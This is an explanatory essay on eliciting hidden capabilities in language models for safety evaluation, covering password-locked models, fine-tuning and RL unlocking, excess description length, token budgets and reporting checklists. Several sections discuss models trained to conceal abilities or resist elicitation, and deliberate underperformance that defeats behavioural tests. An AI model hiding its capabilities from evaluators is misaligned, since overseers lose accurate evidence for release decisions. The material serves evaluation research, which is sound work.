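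Research on backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, complicates the claim that base models already have the ability to reason. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a steering vector computed from a base model's activity made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model represented something relevant to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to produce each behaviour, so the vectors may have supplied part of the connection between representation and behaviour that the base model lacked.

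## How can an evaluator tell whether a capability has been missed?

Zhang and colleagues could calculate that one opening word recovered 35% of the gain from RL because they had the RL-trained model to compare with. An evaluator testing a new model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, usually has no better version of the same model. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt, training or budget that would bring it out.

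To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know the most that users could get out of it:

measured score ≤ best score any user could get ≤ highest score considered safe

Tests establish only the left-hand inequality. Repeated failures put an upper bound on the model's likely success rate under the prompt and settings used, but not under another prompt.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how to argue for the right-hand inequality by comparing the testers with the users. If a red team (people who try to misuse the model as a test) has more skill and labour than the users it stands in for, its best score should be at least as high as theirs. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outperforms the likely pool of lone terrorists, but it does not outperform everyone who might download an open-weight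 model.

Elicitation methods also improve after a test. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as new methods appear, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends thorough elicitation before any open release, and recommends that providers publish capability results as lower bounds, with the test conditions. The comparison with users also assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming. If it is, behavioural tests give no upper bound on its capability, according to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026).

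### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can check an elicitation method if they already know how well the model can perform. *Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, describes one way to do this: train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password is the ceiling, and researchers measure how close an evaluator can get to it without the password.

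In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models on four tasks so that, without a password, each model imitated the answers of a much weaker one. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, taken from GPT-4 for coding and mathematics and from reference answers for the other two tasks. They scored one greedy answer per problem.

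| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Weaker model imitated | After fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Close to the ceiling |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Well below the ceiling |
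| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Close to the ceiling |

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it needed more because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

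The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. On the error-explanation task, the model nearly reached the ceiling when it learned from the strong model's own explanations, so the shortfall in the table probably comes from the reference answers. Demonstrations by the weaker Llama-7B raised scores above Llama-7B's own but often left them far below the ceiling, however many the researchers used. This matters for tests of new models because the best available demonstrations may come from an older model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had elicited some of Claude 3's abilities in this way.

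If good demonstrations are unavailable but someone can check answers, RL is an alternative. In expert iteration, the simplest version they tried, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each on the model's 64 best answers to 640 problems. Expert iteration and one other method recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and error explanation, but only if the locked model sometimes gave good answers. RL worked less well on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped RL reach high scores sooner.

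In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that take less compute. They tested ordinary password-locked models and others they had trained to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it writes, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant models. An evaluator who had tried only prompting and steering would have concluded that those models could not write the code.

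### Abilities that nobody hid

Password-locked models may make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour on the same task shortly before locking it, so that behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. The weak models had also learned by imitating the strong ones, which gave RL some successes to build on. A lock is also a simple rule based on one feature of the prompt, while an ordinary model's performance can depend on its context in much more complicated ways. The researchers therefore consider their results less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

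They also worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be shallow and easy to undo. To check, they trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to digits. Without the password, the models treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the digits unchanged. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned all the functions first and were locked later, but the number was still small.

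An ability that pretraining never brought to the surface may be easier to recover, because no training has suppressed it. Olmo-3, for example, needed only a two-token opening. But when the same researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, they had no password to check whether the model had a hidden ability at all.

### Eliciting or teaching?

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that knowing whether the training used SFT or RL is not enough to tell whether it elicited an ability or taught it. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to vary the training and see how the score changes.

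The number of examples is the easiest thing to vary. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement in bits. Before each training step, they record how well the model predicts the next correct answer. An answer to which it assigns probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, as in the compressed programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. They then compare these costs with the average cost of an answer to new questions once training has finished. The total difference is the excess description length:

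EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), with the sum running over the training examples

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average cost on new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing on a test with four options, so their loss is 2 bits per answer. After training on 1,000 examples, both have an average loss of 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops at once to 0.2, so its excess description length (EDL) is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples. It exceeds the final loss by 0.9 bits on average, so the EDL is 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed a hundredth of the information, which suggests that it already had most of what the task requires.

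Donoway and colleagues expect another sign when training teaches the model a capability. If a task depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, the model cannot do well until it has seen nearly all of them. Seeing each of 50 equally common pieces at least once takes about 225 random examples on average. The information gained per example should therefore rise until the examples cover nearly all the pieces, then fall. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of information gain, so they recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

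These predictions come from simplified mathematical models. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at ICML 2026, reports experiments on several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large share of a model's maximum performance. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

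A low EDL is stronger evidence that training elicited an existing capability than a high EDL is that training taught a new one, because EDL also depends on the training algorithm. A badly chosen learning rate could make a model need many examples to show something it already knew. A low EDL can also occur when a model learns a new rule, if the rule is simple enough to learn from very little information. EDL counts each example once, however many times training repeats it, so it does not measure computing time.

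An evaluator can vary the number of trained parameters instead. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. It also reports that recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. As with TinyLoRA, the gain depends on how well the researchers prompted the model before training.

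### Weaker models, unfamiliar problems and useless examples

If fine-tuning examples teach a skill, they should also help a weaker model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse. The smaller models did learn to predict such solutions better, but this did not help them solve problems.

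One objection is that a larger model has more parameters to adjust and so can learn more from the same text. The researchers tested this by training an adapter on the 32B model, with 0.03% as many adjustable parameters. The model still improved substantially, so training capacity is an unlikely explanation. The comparison supports elicitation but doesn't prove it, because a larger model may also need fewer examples to learn something new, and the smaller models may have been unable to follow R1's long solutions.

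Testing on problems that the training examples do not cover gives a more direct answer. Donoway and colleagues show that if training teaches a rule that applies to a share π of the test questions, the average improvement across the test is π times the improvement on those questions. If the examples cover 10% of a test and accuracy on that part rises by 50 points, accuracy on the whole test should rise by 5 points. If it rises by 40 points instead, training must have changed something that also helps on the other questions.

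Greenblatt and colleagues found improvements of this kind when they fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, such as one category of mathematics problem, and tested them on the other parts. On MATH, the models did as well as if the demonstrations had covered everything, and on MMLU the result varied by subject. Training could also unlock parts locked with different passwords. Such wide improvement is strong evidence of elicitation in these models, but it may happen because removing one general habit unlocks everything at once. An ordinary model's abilities might have to be elicited one by one, so improvement that doesn't spread is weaker evidence of teaching.

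An evaluator can also train the model on examples that cannot teach the skill. Donoway and colleagues prove that random labels have an expected EDL of zero if the model starts out well calibrated, because nothing in them helps with new questions. If a model still improves on random labels, it has probably learned the format of the answers, and the evaluator can subtract that improvement from the gain on correct labels. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar check by fine-tuning locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The increase was too small to explain the main results, but it shows that some unlocking came from training itself rather than from the content of the demonstrations.

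### How much effort do evaluators make?

Developers have begun to describe how they elicit capabilities, though usually briefly. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at the models' maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", and safety behaviour at the lowest setting it deploys, because most use happens there. Using different settings for the two makes sense, but a capability score at maximum reasoning effort may not be an upper bound, because better tools, more attempts or fine-tuning could still raise it.

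In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on a test of running an online influence campaign. The released model refused, so its result didn't show whether it could do the task. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, and found it well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. Redwood Research describes this as one of two common approaches. The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Developers can use a helpful-only model for many tests, but it may still imitate how a person would approach a task when another strategy would suit the model better. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can have the same drawback. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, language model agents worked differently from human experts, checking their score about eight times as often.

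Written promises about elicitation are often less specific than the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework whose developer promised to use fine-tuning, tools and groups of cooperating agents, with resources matched to those of likely attackers. The reviewers gave this part 75% and wanted to know what resources the developer thought attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Outside testers often cannot fill such gaps because they tend to get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

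The difference between light and heavy effort can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it by varying how many tokens an agent (a post-trained model that works in steps with tools such as a command line) may use on a task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

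AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later, expresses the difference as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The upward trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

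Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. In its view, a score that is still rising as tokens are added is a lower bound. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but it shows only that more tokens did not help with that particular prompt and set of tools. *Frontier Lag* recounts that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, observed in 2024 that models which fail without tools often succeed with them.

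Irregular proposes choosing a spending limit per attempt by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks and solves one at $2 per attempt, eight at $10 and nine at $30. The cost per success is $40, then $25, then about $67. The $10 limit is the most economical, but it misses a task that the agent solves at $30. An evaluator may stop at $10 when estimating what an attacker could afford, but should test higher limits when estimating what the model can do.

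### What a result should state

In its checklist, summarised in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the training data and report failed attempts. Without these reports, a reader cannot tell how many prompts the evaluator tried before finding the best one. In joint work, AISI and Irregular also ask evaluators to publish limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test.

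The table sets out the details that a reader needs, with an example from earlier experiments of how much each can change a result.

| Detail | What to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, any worked examples or forced opening, and how many alternatives the evaluator tried | Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 0.0% and 69.0% on MATH-500 with four prompts |
| Samples | Answers per problem, temperature, and how the evaluator chose the final answer | Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 |
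| Token limit | The limit per answer or task, and the share of answers that reached it | DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model fell from 19.1 to 8.3 points when the limit doubled |
| Verifier | What counts as correct, known error rates, and how the check treats badly formatted answers | Tests rejected a listed correct solution for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems |
| Training data | The starting model, the number and source of examples, their overlap with the test, and results from control runs | Fine-tuning on 817 chosen solutions raised an AIME score by 41 points, while 100,000 ordinary ones lowered it by 10 |
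| Compute | The total spent, including failed settings, and the score at several budgets | The best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 to 14 hours |
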